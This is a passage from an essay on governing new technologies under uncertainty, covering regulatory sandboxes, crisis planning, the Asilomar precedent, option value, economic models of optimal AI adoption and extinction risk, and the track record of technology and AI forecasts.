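Regulatory sandboxes put the middle policy into practice. A sandbox is a supervised trial, under relaxed rules, that limits how long a product is used and by how many people. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for new financial products in 2016. Kaivanto argues that these limits keep *R* within the range where evidence can change the decision.

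But a smaller trial does not always change *R*. If it has a thousandth of the users, and the possible harm and benefit both shrink a thousandfold, *R* stays the same. A smaller trial raises *R* if harm grows faster than the number of users, or if the main loss from forbidding the trial would be the knowledge it could have produced. Both can be true of technologies with large-scale effects, which is a good case for trying them on a small scale first.

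Sandboxes work best when regulators know what people will use a product for. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model, so nobody can estimate the consequences of each error. Kaivanto's model therefore supports sandboxes for particular applications of AI but not for the general-purpose models behind them.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments can also prepare for effects they have not predicted. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, contrast two ways of planning. Under "predict-then-act", officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Under "monitor-and-adapt", they prepare responses that would be useful in many possible futures. They also agree on signposts, observable changes that will make them revise the plan.

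Pandemic influenza was at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials prepared for a pandemic. But they did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, which made much of the plan ineffective. The capacity to test large numbers of people for a new disease would have been useful in either an influenza or a COVID-19 pandemic.

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on four kinds of severe AI crisis, including loss of control over an AI system. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. They then asked whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether officials could put it together in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. In this small pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities,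 each at most twice, and it considers the results tentative. They judged that all but one of the 13 would usually need preparation before a crisis began. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

These ratings do not need probabilities, but somebody still has to think of the scenarios. A capability that helps in eight very different crises will probably help in a ninth that nobody imagined, though this is only a reasonable hope. The method also does not specify what should trigger action, so a government that adopts it still has to choose its signposts and decide how much evidence is enough.

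### Recombinant DNA as staged permission

Molecular biologists went through a similar cycle of stopping, monitoring and adapting in the 1970s. They suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or antibiotic resistance. Nobody knew how likely this was, and experts disagreed about whether to take the risk seriously.

At Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists postponed the experiments they considered most dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical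 research, issued detailed guidelines for the laboratories it supported. The feared epidemics did not occur, and tests made scientists more confident in the weakened strains. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

This history is the standard example of staged permission. Scientists first halted the work, then allowed it under strict conditions, and loosened the conditions as evidence came in. Stich's method of estimating each step on the way to an epidemic shows what they needed to measure. For example, without waiting for a disaster, they could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory.

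The good outcome is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that researchers may have managed the danger well, or may have taken an existential gamble and been lucky. There would also have been no epidemics if the experiments had been harmless from the start, in which case the halt mainly delayed useful research. The tests of weakened strains are better evidence because they could have had the opposite result.

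Asilomar also dealt mainly with laboratory accidents. Contained experiments could not show how genetically modified crops would change farming or how companies would use gene patents, because those effects depended on widespread use.

### Can a society consent?

In 2007 an expert group advising the European Commission warned of serious ethical problems if citizens are "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects". Van de Poel, who quotes the group, proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body instead of individual consent. He recognises that a majority might sacrifice a minority for its own benefit, so he adds rights to influence a trial and to withdraw from it, and conditions on fairness.

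The right to withdraw is a problem when a risk is collective. Someone who distrusts a sunscreen containing nanoparticles can buy a different one, but nobody can opt out of damage to the ozone layer. A right to withdraw from such a risk would restore the veto that van de Poel wanted to avoid. He can reply that stronger reasons may override any of his conditions, but then the majority may override a right meant to protect people from it.

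A parliament also represents only its own citizens. The countries that made CFCs could have voted on them, but people elsewhere shared the same atmosphere, and future generations had no vote anywhere. Democratic approval is best understood as authorisation, which is weaker than a patient's consent. It seems adequate for a trial whose effects stay within a country and can be undone. When the effects are global or lasting, many of the people exposed are not represented, so the conditions on containing and reversing harm have to be much stricter.

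### What a small trial can reveal

Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States ran trials of a guaranteed income, many with a control group. Such a trial can show how a payment changes the lives of the families who receive it, but not what would happen to wages and prices if every family received one. Trials of technology have the same limitation, however rigorous they are.

Staging helps in a different way, by limiting how far a technology spreads before people notice a large-scale effect. Suppose that its use doubles every *T* years, and that an effect takes *L* years to become visible after it begins. By the time people notice, use will have grown by a factor of

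2^(*L*/*T*)

If use of a technology doubles every year and its effect takes five years to show, use will have grown 32-fold by then. If regulators slow the growth so that use doubles every five years, use will only have doubled. People who would have benefited from faster growth lose out because of the delay.

Even this advantage depends on somebody looking for the effect. CFC production grew over decades, which left time for many rounds of review, but no one was measuring the ozone layer for damage from CFCs. Slow growth also offers little protection if a small excess can cause an irreversible change. Staged trials work best for effects that build up gradually and show early signs.

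### Stopping a trial that pays

Recombinant DNA research was unusually easy to stop. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that much research depends on public money, which a government can withhold, and that researchers belong to small networks where they can discuss risks calmly. A commercial product is harder to stop because it has paying customers, investors and employees, and the company selling it often has the best data on its effects. A stopping rule that the company can interpret gives little protection. An outside body needs access to the data and the legal power to end the trial, preferably under a rule that everyone accepted before the product made a profit.

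Such a body would often have to act on incomplete evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes giving technical agencies more authority to do this by imposing early controls, which they could tighten or loosen as they learned, though it notes that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts. Agencies can react faster than parliaments, but van de Poel wants democratic approval and a say for the people exposed. As a compromise, a parliament could authorise the trial and set its limits, while an agency decides whether the trial has reached them.

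Some technologies are too cheap and widely available for anyone to stop. When *Social Control of Technological Risks* appeared, a hobbyist could buy a basic gene-editing kit for about $200. An agency cannot supervise thousands of home laboratories the way it supervises a few power stations. It would have to control the supply of materials or intervene in the research before the technique spread.

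Rivals who refuse to join cause a similar problem. If one country stages the release of a technology while its neighbours release it freely, that country gives up some of the benefits and remains exposed to any harm that crosses borders. Mengesha and colleagues observe that competition between AI developers tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless somebody can verify and enforce it. Restraint by one country can still protect its own people from effects that stay local, such as changes in schools or workplaces, and the difference between countries gives both something to compare. Neither advantage applies to a gas that spreads around the world, and a staged trial of one needs the agreement of every major producer.

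## Whether ignorance is a reason to wait or to try

Hardly anyone in this dispute claims to know much about a new technology's large-scale effects at the start. They disagree about where better knowledge comes from. People who want to wait usually assume that it comes with time, as research continues, while people who want to try the technology assume that it comes only with use. Each side also assumes something about whether a society can stop using the technology if it turns out badly. Whether these assumptions are true is a question of fact, and the answer differs from one technology to the next.

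### A worked example

Suppose a society can use a technology for two periods. In each period it yields +10 if it is benign and −14 if it is harmful, and the odds are even. One period of use is therefore worth, on average,

½ × 10 + ½ × (−14) = −2

A society that could learn nothing would leave this technology alone. The table shows the expected result of several policies, counting both periods equally.

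| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Adopt reversibly, and use reveals the truth | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Wait, and research reveals the truth | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a reversible trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | −0.2 | +5 | +4.8 |
| Run the same trial and learn nothing | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

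The +5 appears wherever the society knows the truth by the second period, because half the time the technology is benign and yields 10, and half the time people don't use it and get nothing.

Whether people can stop determines whether adopting is better than doing nothing. Irreversible adoption is the worst policy in the table, at −4, but adoption is worth +3 if people can abandon a harmful technology after one period. If the harm continues at the same rate after they stop, as it partly did with CFCs, the loss in the harmful case is 14 in both periods and the total falls back to −4.

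Whether waiting is better than reversible adoption depends on how the society learns the truth. If research reveals it, waiting is worth 5 and reversible adoption 3, because waiting avoids the first period's expected loss. If research reveals nothing, waiting is worth 0 and reversible adoption is still worth 3. Waiting is worth 5 times the chance that research finds the answer, so it is better only if that chance is above 60%. The speed of learning also matters. In a three-period version where use reveals the truth after one period and research takes two, reversible adoption is worth 8 and waiting 5.

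A small trial is nearly as good as research if it reveals the truth, and very little is lost if it doesn't. It is better than doing nothing if it has more than a 4% chance of revealing the truth, but it needs more than a 64% chance to be better than a full reversible release. This is awkward for supporters of conditional experimentation, because large-scale effects are what small trials are most likely to miss. If only full-scale use can reveal these effects, the best policy is a full release when people can reverse it and no release otherwise.

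The odds also matter. If the chance of harm is one in three, a single period of use is worth +2, and reversible adoption (8.7) is better than waiting for research (6.7). Someone who expects even one period of use to do more good than harm has no reason to delay reversible adoption.

Nobody can supply these odds and payoffs when a technology's effects are unknown, but people can sometimes judge whether they could undo the technology or study its effects in a laboratory.

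### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open while people learn more. Two 1974 papers introduced the idea into the economics of irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody can restore, without knowing how much people will later value it. They showed that if better information will arrive later, comparing average benefits and costs makes developing now look better than it is, even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry separately showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

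If the chance of harm in the worked example is one in three, irreversible adoption is worth 4, so it looks like a good project. But waiting for research to reveal the truth is worth 6.7, even though the society gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first period.

A society that will never learn more about a technology should adopt it if the chance of harm is below 42%, the break-even point used earlier (10/24). A society that can wait to find out whether the technology is harmful should adopt it irreversibly only if the chance is below 26%. Between 26% and 42%, the only reason to wait is that the society will find out.

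The option value described by Arrow, Fisher and Henry favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so it is not a general argument for restricting technology. A ban might be the irreversible step if it would scatter the only people who know how to build something. The argument for waiting also depends on the information arriving in the meantime. One could test this by counting how many past moratoriums ended with an answer to the question that prompted them. The pause in recombinant DNA research would count only in part, since most of the evidence came from work scientists did after the pause.

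### When the prospect of learning justifies less caution

Many decisions are about how much of something to use rather than whether to use it, and in these the prospect of learning can be a reason to use more now. Suppose a town must live for three years on an underground reservoir that is equally likely to hold 3 or 6 units of water. Each doubling of a year's supply adds the same amount to people's welfare. The town should pump 1.27 units in the first year if surveyors will measure the reservoir at the end of that year, but only 1.16 if it won't learn the size until the third year. Although the water is gone once people have used it, the earlier survey lets the town pump more at first because it will still have time to ration if the reservoir turns out to be small.

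*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies the general problem, in which people consume a good that may cause damage later and scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. Later knowledge lets people react, which makes the future less threatening and early restraint less necessary. But if the damage proved severe, people would regret what they had already consumed, which is a reason to hold back.

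The result is that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence measures how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier. In the family of utility functions that economists use most, a single number γ (gamma) fixes both. At consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition is

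γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Economists usually assume that γ is above 1. If it is, expecting the science to improve is no reason to be more cautious about a use that people can adjust later, and it may be a reason to be less cautious. Studies of how much people pay for insurance, or how they invest, can test the assumption.

This complicates the economic case for the precautionary principle. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, name three effects that may support it: irreversibility, the precautionary effect just described, and people's aversion to unknown probabilities. Irreversibility can still favour caution when the precautionary effect does not. The case for precaution is therefore stronger if a technology will be hard to withdraw than if people can scale it back as they learn.

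Even where caution is the best policy, markets may not provide it. Gollier and Treich (2003) find that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when a pollution problem is global. A firm or country that holds back pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply these ideas to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back, and the damage there continues.

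A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being caught:

gain in output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if caught

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each quiet year is mild evidence that no disaster is coming. If the probability starts at *μ*₀, then after *t* quiet years it is

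*μ* = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and suppose that, if so, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Optimal adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do. The safest sectors adopt the technology first, and the others follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

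In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half the sectors hit by a disaster cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. In either case, their formula implies that no more than about 5% of sectors should switch in the first 20 years.

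The 40-year delay depends heavily on a guess about how long a harm would stay hidden. If a coming disaster would become apparent in two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption of the slower-growing technology in about 12 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of that value.

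The result holds only if damage grows with capability and exceeds the output the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, though adoption there should still be gradual. Records of accidents and misuse could help settle which assumption fits AI. Investigators would need to check whether the loss per incident rises with systems' capability, and whether it rises as fast as their economic value.

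In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on use could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. If separate rates aren't possible, the government can still improve matters by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

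The most important assumption here is that learning doesn't depend on use. The disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector or every sector has adopted the technology, so a society learns as much by waiting as by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave for future work the case where early adoption helps people learn.

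History could test whether knowledge of a technology's harms comes with time or from use. If it comes with time, people should discover harms at about the same rate whether a technology spreads slowly or fast. If it comes from use, discoveries should follow the amount of use and appear first where use is heaviest. The evidence from CFCs is mixed. Molina and Rowland's prediction came from chemistry, which looks like learning with time, but Lovelock could measure the gases only because people had already released them.

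### If knowledge comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses the assumption about learning. His model also has two periods. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals that share, so nothing is learned without adoption.

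The reversible adoption in the worked example, worth +3, is a special case of this model. A planner who tries AI in part of the economy and sees no harm is somewhat reassured. With the example's payoffs and even odds, the reassurance is enough to justify going further only if the trial covered at least 29% of the economy. From there on, a trial covering a share *x* is worth

−2 + 5*x*

This is zero at 40% and reaches +3 at full adoption. The best choice is therefore either full adoption or none, and a trial on a tenth of the economy loses 0.2.

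Learning from use also makes a riskier technology worth trying. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 42%. If full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful and people can reverse the adoption, the limit rises to 59%. A planner may thus accept an expected loss at first in order to learn.

Irreversibility makes the answer less extreme. The prospect of learning leads an optimistic planner to adopt less at first, and it may lead a pessimistic one to adopt more. At a one-in-three chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt everywhere, but with Gans's kind of learning the best first step is to adopt in 71% of the economy. At a 44% chance, a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all, but with learning it is worth adopting in 45% of the economy to find out more. At 50%, it is again best not to start.

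Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can find the harm without any adoption. If adoption is reversible, lab learning doesn't change the first step, which depends only on whether the expected benefit of one period of use exceeds the expected harm. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning makes an optimist wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. So when people learn only from use, Gans reverses their case for delay if people can stop, but only weakens it if they can't. He mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and largely leaves aside catastrophic risks.

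His two favourable conditions, learning from use and being able to stop, may be hard to combine because of the Collingridge dilemma. In the worked example, if there is a probability *s* that people cannot stop after a full release, the release is worth

3 − 7*s*

It is better than doing nothing only if *s* is below 43%. At Acemoglu and Lensman's figure of one half, it would be slightly worse. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, so his model does not show how adoption becomes harder to undo as it spreads. Anyone relying on his model should measure each year what it would cost users to switch back, to see whether that cost is rising.

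Researchers can also check where the knowledge comes from. Gans suggests that lab learning works well when a thing behaves the same way inside the laboratory and outside, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It is worse at detecting what happens when people change their behaviour in response. A short test of generative AI in schools might find only that students lose motivation, because it would end before new ways of learning developed. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. For AI, the natural check is to count how many of the harms found after release had already appeared in testing, and the record of releases so far gives some evidence.

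Gans also considers what a government could do besides speeding up or slowing down. It can invest in limiting the damage, for example through cybersecurity and social insurance. In the reversible case, these measures partly replace learning from use, because discovering a harm early matters less when the harm does less damage. The government can also fund alternative designs, so that people have something to switch to if the leading one proves harmful.

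He takes up that last idea in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), a model of two competing technologies whose harms people discover mainly through use. A government may do better to improve the leading technology until its benefits exceed even its possible harms than to spread research money evenly. Holding developers liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand, because they take possible harm into account while people continue to learn, but this requires that developers can pay damages.

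### If the possible loss is extinction

Learning from use cannot help with a harm that would leave nobody alive to apply the lesson. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth that AI might bring. His models include no learning, so they show what a society should do if it must decide using the estimates it already has.

In the simpler model, AI raises consumption by *g* for each year of use and carries a yearly risk *r* of ending humanity. Society should go on using it until

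*v* = *g* / *r*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra income less.

Suppose *g* is 10%. If *r* is 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should use AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10. If *r* is 2%, the ratio is 5, which *v* already exceeds, so society should not use AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only as illustrations.

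At a 1% risk, how long society should use the technology depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion. If γ is 1, *v* rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

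In his second model, society takes the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer life can justify more risk, because it offsets the risk of death directly. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, people with a γ of 2 should accept up to a 29% chance of extinction in exchange.

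Giving more weight to future generations does not always justify more caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but no health benefits, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, which falls to zero when the future counts in full, consistent with the ruin argument. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is above 90% in one of Jones's calculations, because future people would live longer too.

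This last figure depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits. His conclusions also depend on γ, which researchers can partly measure. If γ is 1, the value people put on a year of life, as a multiple of their consumption, should rise only slowly as they get richer, while if γ is 2, that multiple should rise roughly in line with consumption. Researchers can test this by comparing what people at different incomes pay for safety. They can also track whether AI reduces deaths, since the case for accepting large risks depends so much on that.

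A γ of 2 makes Jones's society very cautious about extinction, but in Gollier, Jullien and Treich's model it removes the extra reason for caution that comes from expecting to learn. These results are consistent because a person can be unwilling to gamble with human survival and still be willing to use more of a good when a warning will come in time to cut back.

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to let society pause first. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some of his cases.

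With γ at 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and not to use it at all if the risk is 2%. A long pause would be worthwhile for research that could tell these two risks apart, but only if the research makes progress. It would be a sign of progress if experts who began with very different estimates of the risk moved closer together as they saw the same new evidence, or if tests showed that particular safety measures work on systems more capable than those they were designed for.

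## How well large-scale effects are foreseen

Berry and Hayek both assumed that nobody can foresee what new ways of doing things will bring. Researchers can test this assumption for technology, because people have published forecasts for decades and some researchers have counted how many came true.

People can forecast whether a technology will work, when it will arrive, or what it will do to society once many people use it. In 1930 an engineer could have correctly predicted that CFCs would work in refrigerators and be on sale within a few years, but still not have foreseen the damage they would do to the ozone layer.

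### Whether a technology will work, and when

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later scored the list for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

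Forecasters do worse when they have to name a year. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but 14% of longer ones did. Events happened earlier than predicted as often as later. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

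*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better record. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, drawn from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

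Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from how success was defined. A technology predicted for 2020 could pass Kott and Perconti's test even if it had arrived in 2005, and it only had to be a tested system, on sale or in experimental use. Predicting that engineers will eventually manage something is evidently much easier than predicting the year. Albright suggests that forecasts about computing did well because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume the trend would continue.

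These scores also overstate how well the forecasters did. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast. Suppose ten technologies transform warfare by 2020, and forecasters in the 1990s had named five, four of which are among the ten. They score 80% but have missed six of the ten. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction, and for anyone worried about unknown dangers it is worse. Some of the forecasts may also have helped bring about what they predicted, since armies tend to fund what their advisers expect.

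### How much experts overrate their knowledge

A forecaster who is unsure can still be useful if he knows how unsure he is. Physics is a good place to test whether people know how unsure they are, because physicists state an error range with each measurement, and later experiments show whether the range was wide enough.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists consistently made the uncertainty ranges for their measurements too narrow. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, reported that for one set of 306 measurements of subatomic particles, later values fell outside the stated ranges 7% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual rate for physical measurements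 more generally at about 10% to 40%.

Very large errors are much more common than physicists' stated ranges imply. If errors followed a bell curve, a new result would land more than five standard deviations from the old one less than once in a million times. In the particle data, Shlyakhter and Kammen found that the chance of an error larger than *x* stated standard deviations is close to

e^(−*x*)

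For five standard deviations, this is about 1 in 150.

People are even more overconfident about societies than about physical and environmental quantities. If experts judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 5% of true values would lie more than two standard deviations from the estimate. In Hammitt and Shlyakhter's curves, the share is about 25% for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. By the same curves, experts' 95% ranges would have to be about twice as wide for the measurements and about four times as wide for the projections to contain the true value 95% of the time.

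Some of this evidence comes from nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally closer to actual demand, but the forecasters had narrowed their ranges, so the errors were just as large relative to those ranges. This is much as Jasanoff's account would suggest. However, the forecasters never stated how likely actual demand was to fall within their ranges, so the researchers had to assume a probability of 68%.

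The population data leave out the worst errors. Shlyakhter and Kammen examined United Nations projections, made in the early 1970s, of the 1985 populations of 164 countries. They excluded 31 countries because the errors were extreme. The causes of these errors included unreliable censuses, politically motivated reporting and unexpected migration, often by war refugees. Excluding countries with bad data is reasonable, but planners most need to allow for events such as wars that drive people across borders.

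Weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to practice, since forecasters make many similar predictions and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts how a new technology will affect society may have only one case and wait thirty years to learn the outcome.

Overconfidence can also make research look less valuable than it is. In an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, a project is worth 1 unit on average, but the result could be up to *s* units better or worse, with every value in between equally likely. If *s* is at least 1, knowing the result in advance is worth

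*s*/4 + 1/(4*s*) − 1/2

A planner who believes that *s* is 1 thinks the project cannot make a loss, so he sees no reason to study it first. If *s* is really 4, knowing the result would be worth 0.56 units, more than half the average value of the project. Similarly, someone who is too sure of a technology's danger may ban it without studying it. Hammitt and Shlyakhter add that overconfidence does not always make research look less valuable, and can sometimes make it look too valuable.

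### Castle Bravo

Wider ranges may not be enough if a calculation leaves something out, as happened with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* as 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6.

The bomb used a solid lithium compound as fuel. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. The bomb therefore contained much more usable fuel than the designers expected.

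Bravo's designers had successfully tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, but it used liquid hydrogen fuel, so they learned little about lithium-7 from it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Bravo's explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and endangered ships outside the expected danger zone. Fallout spread over roughly 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 Marshall Islanders. On Rongelap Atoll, people mistook the radioactive powder for snow, and many played in it and ate it.

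The test also had political effects that no yield calculation could have included. It caused a dispute between the United States and Japan, and within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. Concern about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

Castle Bravo shows how large an error one overlooked process can cause, since its yield was nearly double the highest value in any of these predictions. But it is one of 1,030 US nuclear tests and is famous because it went wrong, so it does not show how often designers overlooked an important reaction.

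### What technologies do to societies

Researchers seldom score forecasts of social effects. Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on whether a technology was ready, not on what it did. They left out predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many of these were remarkably good. The US National Academies reviewed several forecasting systems in 2010 and criticised one for concentrating on well-understood technologies and paying too little attention to unlikely events and second-order effects (the further consequences of a technology's first effects).

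Kott and Perconti describe one of the few tests of long-range forecasts outside engineering. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen over the next thirty years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 forecasts are too few to show how much.

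In a much larger test, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Few of the questions were about technology, but a technology's social effects depend partly on elections, markets and wars, so there is little reason to expect experts to predict those effects any better.

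Forecasts of harm are hard to score even afterwards, because people react to them. In *Better forecasts*, the forecasting consultant Vanston writes that the best forecasts often do not come true because decision-makers prevent what they predict. If every country had stopped making CFCs in 1974, the ozone layer would have suffered much less damage, and someone careless might have concluded that Molina and Rowland's warning was wrong. The harms that do occur are more often ones that nobody predicted or that people ignored early warnings about. A list of past disasters can therefore make foresight look worse than it was, though a list of published forecasts can make it look better.

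### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's 2025 review found that, on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average chance of about 10% to the results AI systems later achieved, and the experts about 25%. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and the experts at about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

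Some forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved in the opposite direction. The typical predicted date for "weakly general AI" has become later, which suggests that forecasters came to see their earlier dates as too soon. The site's definition requires a single system to pass several different tests, including one on an old video game, so the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on exams while overestimating progress towards general ability.

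These forecasts concern what AI systems can do, which is easier to check than how those systems affect society. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes forecasting AI's social effects as central to risk assessment and very challenging. It recommends studying how people use AI systems and revising the forecasts in light of the findings.

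### What a survey of experts can show

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts estimated the likelihood of each of five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

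The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies continued their existing practices. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures against AI risks, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more. The table shows the average estimates for four of the risks.

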